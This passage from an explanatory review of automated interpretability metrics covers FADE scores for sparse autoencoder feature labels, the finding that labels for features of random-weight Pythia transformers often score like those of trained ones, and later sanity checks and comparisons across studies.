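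The discrimination score can't separate all overlapping features. The paper proves that detection gives the same score to two features that have the same label and activate on the same texts. The discrimination score can't separate these features either, because no text activates only one of them. If they are in different layers, adding the layer to the label would at least let users tell them apart.

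The study also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. For "plural nouns", this means dividing by 101. Rewording a label easily avoids the correction, since the score for "nouns in the plural" would stay the same if no other feature had exactly that label.

### Bad labels and features without a clear label

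When a label scores badly, the explainer may have missed what the feature responds to, or the feature may respond to so many things that no short label would fit. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to help tell these causes apart. It scores each label in four ways:

- Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
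- Responsiveness measures whether existing texts that a judge rates as showing the concept activate the feature more strongly than the others.
- Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether strong activations fall only on the concept. It is the inverse version of AUPRC.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × inverse AUC − 1|, so they run from 0 to 1.

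The pattern of scores can suggest what is wrong. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from this label seldom activated the feature, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. The label was close but too general. For another feature, the label named the main concept but purity was low, which suggests that the feature has several meanings. A third feature responded to the word "each" and to many unrelated words, and its clarity and purity were both low. It may have no good short label, although low scores for one label don't prove that.

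Writing new labels for the same kind of feature is a more direct test. Puri and colleagues compared labels from Neuronpedia with their own for two sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 randomly chosen features in most of their experiments. The average scores were:

| Autoencoder | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
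| 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Better labels raised every score, so Neuronpedia's low scores were at least partly due to its labels. Some of the improvement may be specific to FADE, because the researchers had used it to refine the prompt for generating their labels.

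The remaining gap is harder to explain. Using the stronger GPT-4o as the explainer instead of GPT-4o mini raised clarity only from 0.58 to 0.61. Showing the explainer 50 activating samples instead of five raised it from 0.56 to 0.60. These small gains might mean many features are hard to describe, but they may also reflect the limits of the 2024 models and of the judge. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with GPT-4o on only 79% of the texts that GPT-4o considered clear examples of a concept.

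The comparison with neurons also shows why one score isn't enough. With labels from the same method, neurons of Gemma 2 2B had higher clarity than sparse autoencoder features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69), so clarity alone would make the neurons' labels look better. Puri and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoder features have fewer meanings but need more precise labels.

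FADE also supports the audit's warning about simulation scores. Among the labels the Transluce system generated for Llama 3.1 8B neurons, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than average, and their purity was below average.

### Features of networks with random weights

Labels can also score well on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer is the standard design for such models, and it begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers compared five versions:

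- the trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its initial random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the trained model with random noise in place of each embedding, so that a word looks different every time it appears.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and then acted as the judge. In the main test, called fuzzing, the judge receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to decide whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The researchers measured the judge's accuracy by AUC.

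In many settings, features from the models with random weights scored about as well as features from the trained model. Features from the version with random noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect meaningless features. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

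The token embeddings probably explain this. Even when all the weights are random, each token has its own fixed embedding, and later layers can still carry information about which token it was. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active only on "small" or "tasks", and such a feature is easy to label. Replacing the embeddings with fresh noise destroys this information.

Heap and colleagues checked how specific the features were by measuring how each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

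H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its top examples. This quantity, the entropy, is zero for a feature that activates on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models it rose in later layers, while in the models with random weights it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well.

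"The word 'tasks'" may be an accurate label for a feature of a random network, so the result doesn't show that high-scoring labels are wrong. Someone who only wants to predict activations can use the label, but its high score isn't evidence that the network has learned a concept. Publishing scores separately for features with low and high entropy would make readers less likely to treat it as such evidence.

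Averages also hide bad labels. In one random network, a feature responded most strongly to "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or bodies with authority.

The researchers limit their claim to average scores and don't argue that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned concepts. They tested one family of models and used one model to write and judge the labels. They cite a study of chess games in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest language differs from chess because words and the concepts they name are already sparse in the input.

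### Later controls

In a later study of a trained language model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set either the directions of the autoencoder's features or their activation patterns to random values. These autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also came close on two tests of usefulness, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few features and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the model's behaviour. The problem that Heap and colleagues found therefore also occurs with trained language models.

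Scores that use concept annotations may do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several scores on two annotated image collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. When the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, the scores that match features to annotated concepts fell sharply, and another score, TAPAScore, dropped almost to zero. The other scores didn't clearly separate trained autoencoders from both controls.

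This is encouraging, but an untrained autoencoder is an easier control to beat than those in the language studies. Heap and colleagues fully trained their autoencoders on random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues randomised only part of each autoencoder. Testing the annotation-based scores against those controls would show whether the scores solve the same problem.

### Comparing the results

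| Study | Units | Source of concept annotations | Inputs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with high-scoring labels | GPT-3.5, with human checks | Sentences written from the label, and text that activates the neuron | Precision, recall, F1 | 0.64, 0.50, 0.56 |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Sparse autoencoder features | Token patterns derived from activations | Activating passages and text that matches the patterns | Precision, recall | 0.97 and 0.56 for one feature, 0.06 and 0.05 for another |
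| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | Some features of AI-text detectors | Regular expressions written from labels | Not stated | F1 | At least 0.995 for about half |
| *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* | 722 features of two language models | None, since it compares labels with each other | None | Share of features with a shared label | 82% |
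| Puri and colleagues | Features of Gemma 2 2B with Neuronpedia labels (16,000-feature autoencoder) | GPT-4o mini | Texts written from the label, random texts, and texts from several activation levels | Clarity, responsiveness, purity | 0.43, 0.67, 0.60 |
| Heap and colleagues | 100 features per autoencoder, Pythia models | Llama 3.1 70B, as judge | Passages with active or inactive tokens marked | AUC | Often similar for trained and random models |

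These results cannot be ranked by their scores alone, because the same label for the same unit can score very differently on different tests. On the full 10,000 images, the label "bridge" has an F1 of 0.27. On the small test modelled on the 2023 audit, its precision is 19/23 and its recall is 19/36, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Its clarity would be about 0.75, because 80% of bridge images and 5% of random images activate the unit.

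The studies also differ in their choice of units. Huang and colleagues took only labels that already had high scores, while Puri and colleagues sampled features at random. The text detectors contain many features for single words and punctuation marks, which are easier to label than abstract concepts. Even if all three had used F1 on ordinary text, the differences between their results could reflect the choice of units as much as the quality of the labels.

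The age of the labels also matters, because GPT-4 wrote those in the 2023 audit and a newer model wrote those for the text detectors. But the units changed from neurons to sparse autoencoder features over the same period, so the higher F1 in the later study doesn't show how much explainers have improved. To measure that, testers would have to give old and new explainers the same units and score their labels on the same inputs, much as Oikarinen and colleagues did when they compared five labeling methods for image networks.
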